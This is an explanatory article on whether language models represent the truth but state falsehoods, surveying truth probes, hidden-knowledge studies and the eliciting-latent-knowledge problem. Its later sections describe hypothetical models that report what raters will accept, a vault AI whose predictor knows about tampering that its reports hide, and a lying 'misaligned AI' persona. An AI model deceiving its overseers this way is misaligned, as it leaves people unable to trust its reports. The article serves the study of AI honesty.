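# When a language model represents the truth but states a falsehood: reassuring or alarming?

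## What does it mean for a model to know one thing and say another?

A language model sometimes gives a false answer even though the numbers it computes internally carry enough information to recover the true one. Researchers show this by training a second, far smaller program to predict from those numbers whether an answer is true, then checking whether it does better than the model's own answers. The knowledge-output gap is how much better an observer can predict the truth from the model's internal numbers than from its answers.

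In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, whether spicy food can give you ulcers, and it said yes. This is a popular misconception; according to the reference answer, the cause is a bacterium. The question comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to draw out such misconceptions. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on LLaMA-7B's internal numbers, using true and false answers from the same benchmark. The best classifier correctly sorted 83.3% of held-out answers as true or false, while the model's own answers were true less than a third of the time.

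Li and colleagues published only the total, not a result for the ulcer answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives both the model's answer and a classifier's answer for a single question, whether Sting is a police officer. Sting is a singer whose band was the Police. The language model put a high probability on "yes", but a classifier applied to the model's internal numbers rated "no" as more likely.

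### How developers train a language model

Training has two main stages. In the first, developers give the network a very large body of text and have it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually followed slightly more likely in future. This rewards the network for imitating what people write, including their mistakes. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, as Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues noted in *Truthful AI* (2021).

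LLaMA-7B had only been pretrained when Li and colleagues tested it, so no rater had taught it the ulcer answer. It most likely learned the claim from text.

In the second stage, the model writes answers, and a person, a program that checks answers, or a reward model scores them. A reward model is a separate network trained to predict how people would score an answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. When the scores come from people, directly or through a reward model, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Modern chatbots go through both stages.

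*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) points out that ratings in the second stage reward answers people accept, while nothing directly supervises the model's internal states, which users don't see. Training still changes those states by changing the weights that produce them, but only in ways that raise the answer's score.

### Activations and truth probes

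When a model reads a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They are computed anew for each text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

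A truth probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and outputs the probability that a statement or answer is true. Most truth probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the products. In symbols,

z = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where x₁ to xₙ are the activations at one place in the network, θ₁ to θₙ are the probe's own weights and p is the probability of "true". The second line is the logistic function, which squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. One can picture the activations as a point in a space with n dimensions. The probe's weights then pick out one direction in that space, and z measures how far along it the point lies. Hence the phrase "truth direction", which appears in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and much work since.

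Finding the weights requires labelled examples. Li and colleagues paired the TruthfulQA questions with their listed answers to get 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole answer. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that give a high p to the true pairs and a low p to the false ones. They repeated this for every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in every layer. The probes on many heads did no better than chance, and the best was on the 18th head of the 14th layer. The method has changed little since. The probes in *Believe It or Not* (2025) are also logistic regressions on final-token activations, taken from layer 35 of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, with 200 true and false questions as examples.

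A probe with many weights can memorise its examples, so it should be judged on held-out examples, meaning ones not used to fit it. Li and colleagues fitted on four fifths of their pairs and tested on the rest. This test was fairly mild because they split the data by pair, so other answers to the same question could be in the fitting set. Their 83.3% is also somewhat inflated, because it is the best score from any head on the same pairs used to compare the heads. Villuri and colleagues set a harder test using logic problems with 30 different structures. They fitted the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. They also chose which layer to read without looking at the test structure.

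Even a clean split does not show what the probe detects. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations, without access to the question or any model's activations. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy on a two-answer version of TruthfulQA. The questions are about misconceptions, so a true answer is often a denial (the reference answer on ulcers begins with "No"). Some of the probe's 83.3% accuracy may come from the same cues, but the two figures come from different versions of the benchmark, so one cannot simply subtract them.

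Accuracy also depends on where one puts the cut-off between "true" and "false". Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It uses only the ranking of the scores. It is the chance that a random true item gets a higher score than a random false one. Suppose a probe gives four statements these scores:

| Statement | Label | Probe's score |
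|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | true | 0.9 |
| Bats are mammals | true | 0.4 |
| Spicy food causes ulcers | false | 0.6 |
| Lyon is in Italy | false | 0.2 |

The true statement scores higher than the false one in three of the four possible pairs, all except bats against spicy food, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe classifies only two of the four statements correctly. An AUROC of 1.0 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means false statements tend to score higher than true ones. Ties count as half, so a model that answers "yes" to every question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever it represents internally.

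### Four senses of "knows"

The claim that LLaMA-7B "knows" spicy food does not cause ulcers could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

It could mean that an observer can decode the truth from the model's activations even though its answer is false. Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows a fact at a given layer to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from that layer's activations, and expresses the fact to the degree that one can predict it from the model's answer. They measure both by AUROC, and the knowledge-output gap is the difference between the two scores. Its size depends heavily on the task and on how one reads the model's answer. Decodability is also a weak form of knowledge, because the probe learns from labelled examples and the model often answers without any.

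Knowing could mean that the model uses the information, so that the activations the probe reads affect what the model does next. Liu and colleagues warn that a successful probe does not show this, and that a failed probe does not rule it out. To find out, one has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues shifted LLaMA-7B's activations as it wrote, in directions that separate true answers from false ones, and it gave true answers more often. However, it still wrote that spicy foods can cause ulcers.

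Knowing a fact could mean that the model would assert it if someone asked, which is how people usually find out what other people know. By this standard, LLaMA-7B doesn't know the fact about ulcers, at least when the question is worded that way. Wording matters a good deal. Li and colleagues mention that users have found a model can get a question wrong in one context and right in another.

Or it could mean that the model believes the fact in a fuller sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives the example that a model which believes Paris is the capital of France will recall this when asked and also rely on it in related situations. Similarly, a model that believed bacteria cause ulcers ought to bring up antibiotics when a user describes an ulcer. Evans and colleagues expect a good method of ascribing beliefs to identify beliefs that predict what the system does where it acts competently, and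 that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Philosophers have proposed stricter standards, and it is unclear how many of them a truth probe can meet. A probe's accuracy alone is evidence only that the model knows the fact in the decoding sense.

### Truthful and honest

Evans and colleagues also distinguish truthfulness from honesty, which people conflate in ordinary speech. An AI system is truthful if it states only true things, and honest if it states only things it believes. We can check truthfulness by comparing the system's statements with the world, but to check honesty we need to know its beliefs. They call a system undeluded if it believes only true things.

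A model that has absorbed the myth that spicy food causes ulcers and repeats it is honest but not truthful. A model that represents the bacterial explanation as true but still answers "spicy food" is neither. Since an honest model states only what it believes, a false answer means that the model has a false belief, is being dishonest, or both. Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the hope that they can tell which. To do that, a probe must track what the model believes even when the belief is false. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers some evidence that probes tend to do this, but it is hard to achieve because researchers label their examples by the facts, not by the model's beliefs.

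Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They treat a system's beliefs as a probability model of its surroundings. The system's answer to a question about a quantity is honest if, given what it has observed, no other value is more probable under that model. Their example is a weather reporter that receives temperature, rainfall and wind speed and is asked about sunshine, which nobody measured. Its honest answer is its best guess, which may be wrong.

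Lying requires more than dishonesty in this sense. *The MASK Benchmark* follows the usual definition, in which a liar makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept it. Probes do not measure intent, so a gap between a model's activations and its answers is not by itself evidence of a lie.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard formulation of the worry that a model's reports might differ from what it knows. Its example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so they have an AI operate them.

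This AI is built around a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show if the AI carried them out. People judge these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

Some actions produce a video that appears to show the diamond even though it is gone. A fake might be sitting on the pedestal, or someone might have tampered with the camera. People who see only the video will approve. But the predictor got the video right, so it must somehow have represented the tampering that made the camera still show a diamond. This is latent knowledge, information that the model has but the people asking cannot observe.

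The obvious remedy is to ask the model what it knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a second output on the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter only where they are sure of the answer, so they would use easy cases, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that the reporter also answers correctly in the hard cases.

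At least two reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reports, in human terms, what the predictor represents as true. The predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack"; the direct translator finds the diamond among the points and outputs the matching category. A human simulator uses the actions and the predicted video to work out what a human viewer would conclude, and reports that.

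In the easy cases the viewer's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give identical answers and training scores them the same. When a deception succeeds, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Gradient descent is the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, and Christiano and colleagues write, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find." One reason to fear that it would favour the human simulator is that human labels contain human mistakes. Their argument is theoretical. They assume a simplified predictor and describe what could go wrong, without estimating how often it would.

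Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator", which also covers raters other than a human watching a video. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If every label is right, the data fit equally well with a model that predicts correctness and one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two models give different answers on code with bugs the engineer would miss.

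Chatbots have the same parts, though less neatly separated. The activations correspond to the predictor's internal state, and anything that turns them into answers counts as a reporter, including the model's own output, a further-trained version of the model, or a truth probe. If asked about ulcers, a direct translator would give whatever explanation the model represents as true, while a human simulator would give the one its rater believes.

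### Two readings of the gap

On the optimistic view, the gap between what a model represents and what it says is good news, because the model represents the truth in a simple form that a small probe can find with a modest number of labelled examples. People can therefore read out the truth, or train the model to report it.

On the pessimistic reading, the gap means that training has begun to separate what a model reports from what it represents as true. A model needs that separation to tell its raters whatever they will accept.

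## How much of what a model knows is missing from its answers?

Both readings assume that a model's activations hold something its answers lack. How much the answers lack depends on what counts as an answer. It could be the text the model writes, the scores it gives to every possible token before writing each one, or its reply when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. A probe of the activations is often far more accurate than the text, but its lead over the scores is usually much smaller, with one important exception.

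### Correct answers that a model never writes

The Volvo B58 is a bus, made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, so the question of who produces the Volvo B58 is easy to get wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put it to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and collected the different answers it gave. They added the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which the model had not produced in 1,000 attempts, and scored each answer in several ways:

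| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

P(True) is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The probe reads the model's activations after the model has processed the question and the answer.

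Gekhman and colleagues define how well a model knows a fact, relative to a given score, as

K = (correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

K is similar to an AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. The two correct and four wrong answers here make eight pairs. The probability of writing an answer ranks 3 of these pairs correctly, P(True) ranks 5 and the probe ranks all 8. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its activations reaches a higher K than any score that uses only its output probabilities. K measures only ranking. The probe's highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers.

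The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if the model had not produced it, and had another language model judge which answers were correct. They also kept every person, product and company in the test questions out of the questions used to fit the probe, so the probe could not have learned the facts itself.

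The probe had the highest K for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score (for example, 0.70 against 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. Llama's gap is small because of P(True), which was the best output score throughout. The probe's lead over Llama's probability of writing the answer was much larger, so Llama could often recognise a correct answer that it was unlikely to write. A smaller run on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, gave a gap of 12.5%.

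For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never wrote it in those samples. The figure is 7.2% if we count only cases where the model gave the answer a probability below 1%. Some of these top rankings may be luck, because a question can have few distinct candidates, as the Volvo question does. Still, the effect lowers accuracy in practice. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sample the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

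Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. They suggest that the second stage of training might cause it by concentrating probability on one answer or rewarding fluent style over accuracy, but they did not test this.

When a model answers incorrectly, it sometimes ranks the right answer just below the one it gives. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving Olympia a high score. When they tested Llama 3 8B on questions drawn from the database DBpedia, the correct answer was the highest-scoring token 17.2% of the time and among the five highest-scoring tokens 57.9% of the time.

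The second figure is too generous because Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Olympic" would count for Olympia. By this rule, Qwen2-1.5B had the correct answer among its top 100 tokens for 75.3% of questions about the most popular entities, yet it scored only 1.2% when it answered normally. A more convincing result comes from prompts that allow the model to reply "unsure". When Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens for that reply, Llama 3 70B's score on the same popular entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. On some questions, then, the model had replied "unsure" when it could have given the correct answer, and the output scores were enough to find that answer without a probe.

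Larger models store nearly all the facts such tests ask about but cannot always retrieve them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts tested. They fail to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% when they can reason in writing before answering. Outsiders have no access to GPT-5's activations, so the claim about what it encodes must be based on its behavior. These models can recover most of the missing knowledge by reasoning before they answer.

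### Most disagreements are not contradictions

In 2023, Liu and colleagues studied how a probe's answers differ from a model's output probabilities, using two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tested three sets of questions: search-engine questions with yes-or-no answers (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true-or-false factual claims (CREAK). GPT-J's probe was slightly more accurate than its output on BoolQ (62.5% against 61.8%), more accurate on SciQ (88.6% against 84.1%) and far more accurate on CREAK (71.0% against 50.4%).

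Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the output and the probe by how confident each was. In confabulation, the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In deception, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They took the word "deception" from earlier papers and do not mean that the model intends anything. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

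Deception in this sense was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the output rarely disagreed confidently, and the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. Averaging the two predictions beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, which would not happen if the probe captured all the information in the output.

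The comparison also favoured the probe because it had labelled examples to learn from. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on true question-answer pairs, its own output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

Answers that are right 50.4% of the time on true-or-false claims are no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and thought a better one might change the result, especially on CREAK. A model can also be right 50% of the time by giving the same answer every time, even if the scores it assigns to claims separate true ones from false ones quite well.

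### A threshold in the wrong place

Villuri and colleagues studied this failure in Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion weights. They gave it premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed. The rest were foils, each differing from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two nouns swapped between halves of the sentence. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%. Reversing the order of the options in the prompt made no difference.

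A probe on the model's 18th layer reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not been fitted on. Part of that score reflects how plausible each conclusion sounds by itself. A probe without the premises still reached 0.817, because a sentence with a stray "not" often looks odd. But when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the probe without premises fell to 0.592 while the probe with premises still reached 0.915, so the model does seem to compute whether the conclusion follows.

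Villuri and colleagues then looked at the output margin, which here is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO:

m = s(YES) − s(NO)

If the model must choose one of the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin m is above 0. All 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it would answer YES every time. The margin still had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information was present in the model's final scores and disappeared when the model turned a score into a word.

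Suppose a model gives two valid conclusions margins of 4.1 and 3.4, and two invalid ones margins of 2.5 and 1.8. It ranks both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, but it answers YES to all four because every margin is above 0. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would make all four answers correct.

Villuri and colleagues made this correction with a single threshold. As with the probe, they tested it only on logical structures they had not used to set it. The threshold was about 2.93 whichever structure they held out, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions follow.

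Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The ranking of the conclusions by margin changed much less (rank correlation 0.79). The examples seem to have mostly shifted the model's threshold and taught it little logic. When the model could write out its reasoning first, its accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the 89.8% the probe achieved without written reasoning.

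The correction carries over only partly to other phrasings of the question, because a new phrasing can move the margins. A threshold set on one phrasing gave 77–83% accuracy on another when the two phrasings' average margins were similarly far from zero, and 63–75% when they differed by two standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues tested five models on 90 combinations of phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while how well the margin ranked valid conclusions above foils changed far less. They also tried arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. With these labels and one option order, the 4-billion-weight Qwen model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The model could tell valid conclusions from foils but had swapped the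 labels, which moving a threshold cannot fix.

Larger models in the same family had less need of the correction:

| Measure | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the text the model writes | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when it must choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
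| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

At 8 billion weights, the probe and the margin are nearly equal. The written answers got worse because 113 of the 1,200 replies did not follow the format instruction and contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing only the probe with the written answers would wrongly suggest that the larger model hides more than the 4-billion-weight model.

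The small remaining difference between probe and margin is 0.076 for the smallest model and about 0.01 for the others, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Still, the probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 items that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between margin and probe to sort cases where a model's answers look no better than guessing:

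| Regime | Output margin | Probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a corrected threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | ranks well | access to the activations |
| Absent | low | equally low | nothing, because there is no verdict to recover |

A single model can show a mixture. Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated on the logic problems, with a little concealment on top.

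To check that their method would not always find hidden knowledge, they built a task in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must say whether a given final position is right. The wrong positions were correct endpoints of other paths, so no position looked more plausible than any other. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to guessing, so the model probably never worked out where the ant ended up. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which is a modest but clear case of partial concealment.

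The comparison relies on one-word answers. Many studies of hidden knowledge instead let the model write a full answer and then train a probe to predict whether it was correct. Villuri and colleagues tried this too, and found that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, matched or outperformed a probe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, with two strong language models judging correctness strictly, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. When a keyword match decided which answers were correct, the labels depended on wording, and the probes looked better than they were.

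When a model writes freely, its activations may still contain information missing from its text, but a probe's success doesn't show this until someone has compared the probe's performance with what can be learned from the text alone. This problem affects Gekhman and colleagues' results less, because the answers they study are short names and they compare answers to the same question.

Villuri and colleagues also tested versions of the models that had only been through pretraining, to find out where the misplaced threshold comes from. The pretrained 0.6-billion-parameter model already had the problem. Its margin ranked conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and the model answered YES almost every time. The pretrained 4-billion-parameter model had an average margin close to zero and was right 91.4% of the time. So the bias towards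 YES came from pretraining, not from raters, and went away with size. Raters may have made it worse in the small model, where the average margin was larger after the second stage of training, but the two versions needed different prompt formats, so the comparison is inconclusive.

These models have at most 8 billion weights, and the tasks are artificial, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to ordinary questions.

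### Common misconceptions

On one kind of ordinary question, the gap does not close. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared probes with output measures on TruthfulQA. They used P(True), the entropy of the next token (how widely the model spreads its probability) and semantic entropy (how much several sampled answers differ in meaning). The figures are AUROCs:

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
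|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

A misplaced threshold cannot explain these figures, because AUROC depends only on ranking. In the terms of Villuri and colleagues, this looks like concealment.

It is specific to misconceptions. On science exam questions, common-sense questions and fact checking, Qwen2-7B's P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95, and a classifier on its activations reached 0.91 to 0.97. In the same set of runs P(True) fell to 0.48 on TruthfulQA, where the classifier reached 0.93. (The table above has 0.64 for the same model, so the output measure is sensitive to details of the set-up, but it is poor either way.)

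Cho and colleagues used a very simple probe, which judged a new answer by whether its activations were closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of what the full data gave. They also added the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations as it wrote, and the share of wrong answers fell from 56% to 52%. Subtracting the direction raised the share to 61%, while random directions changed it by less than a percentage point. The direction therefore has some influence on what the model writes, but most of the errors remain.

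Cho and colleagues think output measures fail here because the model asserts the misconception confidently, so its output reflects what it believes rather than what is correct. If so, it is not obvious what the probe detects. The model might represent the truth alongside the popular belief, or the probe, which learned from human labels, might have found something that only correlates with correct answers in this benchmark.

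Wording is the most likely explanation. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Their classifier, based on six features of the wording, had an AUROC of 0.715, higher than any output measure in the table and not far below GPT-2's probe. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar classifier, with an AUROC of 0.731, and attributes its success to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged while the false ones are short and flat. The paper also reports that a separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, scored 0.311 on TruthfulQA because it rated the confident falsehoods higher. A reversed ranking on this benchmark can therefore arise without a model hiding anything.

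Cho and colleagues checked whether wording could explain their probe's results. A probe that used only the length of the answer scored 0.54, while their own scored 0.926 on paraphrases it had not seen. But a paraphrase of "No, bacteria cause ulcers" will usually still be a denial, and they list negation as one of the issues they did not address.

Namjoo and colleagues built a more direct test, a set of misconception questions in which the false answers contain hedging and negation and the true answers are plain assertions. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7% right, well below chance, so it had learned the style of the answers. Cho and colleagues' probe, which scored 0.97 on the same model with ordinary TruthfulQA, is a different classifier and might behave differently. Namjoo and colleagues also removed the TruthfulQA pairs whose wording most revealed the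 true answer, leaving 476 of 790. On these, their six features barely distinguish true answers from false ones (0.528). Running the probes on the remaining pairs would show how much of the gap depends on wording.

The probes also transferred badly. When they were fitted on TruthfulQA alone, their average scores on the three other kinds of question ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Fitting on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models, so there may be a shared signal that a single dataset is not enough to identify. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can also fit the wrong variable and still pass its validation tests.

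Even so, wording probably does not explain all of the large gap between 0.715 and 0.94. A method fitted without any correctness labels reached 0.85 on Mistral-7B and 0.80 on Qwen2-7B, though only 0.54 on GPT-2.

### Which part of the gap matters

A misplaced threshold gives little support to either the alarming or the reassuring view. Qwen3-0.6B said YES to valid and invalid conclusions alike, and so did its pretrained version, before anyone had rated its answers. A model that had learned to tell raters what they believe would not do this. The case also doesn't support the optimistic claim that probes are a good way to get at the truth, since reading the output scores works almost as well.

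Failures of recall are similar. If a model finds the answer once it can reason in writing, or recognises it when someone else proposes it, it most likely failed to retrieve the fact earlier, rather than having learned to report something else.

In the remaining cases, the activations rank answers better than any output score does. Gekhman and colleagues' gap of 14% to 57% is of this kind, since moving a threshold does not change a ranking. Some of the gap may arise because the probe was fitted for the task and P(True) was not. That advantage disappeared on two of three datasets when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model. The rest of the gap is not obviously reassuring or alarming, because the errors in Gekhman and colleagues' study are wrong names of bus makers and record labels, which no rater would have a reason to prefer.

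Misconceptions are different because the errors lean towards what people believe, so a direct translator and a human simulator would answer these questions differently. An optimist can point out that a few dozen labelled examples were enough to find the signal, but a pessimist can reply that the output still follows popular opinion.

However, the gap was already there in GPT-2, which had only been pretrained. If raters make it worse, it should grow during the second stage of training. In Cho and colleagues' figures, the probe beats the best output measure by 0.24 on both GPT-2 models, by 0.37 on Mistral-7B and by 0.30 on Qwen2-7B. The last two had been trained further as chatbots, but they are also far larger, and a bigger model may represent the truth more clearly. Every model in the study with fewer than a billion weights was only pretrained and every larger one had further training, so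 we cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Researchers can open a gap on purpose by training a model to answer falsely, but that does not tell us whether ordinary ratings do the same. A fair test would compare one model before and after training on ratings, using questions about common misconceptions whose wording doesn't hint at the answer.

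## Why might the gap be good news?

An optimist can accept that training on ratings sometimes teaches a model to give false answers, as long as the truth stays easy to find in the activations. Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, made an influential version of this argument in December 2022 to explain why a method he and three colleagues had just published might lead to one that works on models that know more than people do. His argument covers only models that do not actively obscure their own representations.

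### Why truth might be easy to find

Burns's first premise is that a model predicts text better if it can tell whether the text is accurate. If the first ten statements in a document are accurate, the eleventh probably is too. Models learn to recognise whether a film review is favourable because that also helps them predict the next words.

The premise might extend to things that no person knows. Burns imagined a prompt with many very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, and then one more question. A good enough predictor should continue with another correct answer if it can work one out. To do that, it has to recognize that the earlier answers were correct.

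The second premise is that neural networks tend to represent useful features simply, often as directions in the space of activations. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, are a well-known example. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Similarly, when a network learns from unlabeled photographs, a linear classifier on its activations can sort the photographs into categories quite accurately. Burns expected future models to represent truth about as simply as current ones represent sentiment.

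Truth also follows logical rules, unlike most features of a text. If "cats are mammals" is true, then "cats are not mammals" is false, but both sentences are about cats and in English. One could therefore search a model's activations for a feature that flips whenever a statement is negated, without labeling any statements as true or false.

Such a search would probably find more than one feature. A model that predicts human text would benefit from representing what a person would say is true, and that feature also flips when a statement is negated. Burns thought there would be few others. It may help a model to track whether an answer is right and whether people would think so, but it would rarely help to track what Bill Gates would think. Picking the right one of two candidates takes one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking from eight takes three bits, and from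 1,024 takes ten. Burns guessed that one to three bits would be needed, and he thought that even ten would make little difference.

### A test on questions that people cannot answer

Burns suggested a way to get the last bit without labels. Suppose the search finds two features, A and B, that agree on every question people can answer. Researchers then read both features on questions that only the model can answer. Feature A gives probabilities such as 0.52, 0.47 and 0.55, while feature B gives 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. A person would say "I don't know" to these questions, so A seems to represent what a human would say, and B the model's own belief.

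The test works only where people know they are ignorant. In the SmartVault example, the person watching the doctored video is confident that the diamond is safe. A feature that tracked the viewer's conclusion would be as confident as one that tracked the diamond, so we could not use confidence to distinguish them. The test has the same problem with common misconceptions, because people who believe spicy food causes ulcers do not feel unsure about it.

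Burns also considered a third candidate, "what a misaligned AI would say", which would be confident as well. He suggested that lying takes deliberation, so the activations behind a lying persona should contain signs of when it lies. The questions on which the honest and lying answers differ should then be easier to predict from the lying persona's representations than from the honest persona's. He offered this only as a rough sketch.

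### Is "report the truth" simpler than "minimize loss"?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge, replied in the comments that he mostly agreed. If a model represents truth as a direction, he argued, a reporter that reads off that direction is much simpler than almost any of the report's cheating reporters. A human simulator needs more computation because it has to model a person's reasoning. Christiano therefore did not think other truth-like features were a big problem, provided the simple representation exists.

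He was less sure that it would exist in a model that has knowledge people lack, because he saw no clear reason why such a model would represent claims in ordinary language in a very simple way. Burns himself had raised a related worry. MuZero, a game-playing system, has superhuman concepts about its games but doesn't connect them to language, and a language model might likewise have knowledge that it never connects to the sentences people ask about.

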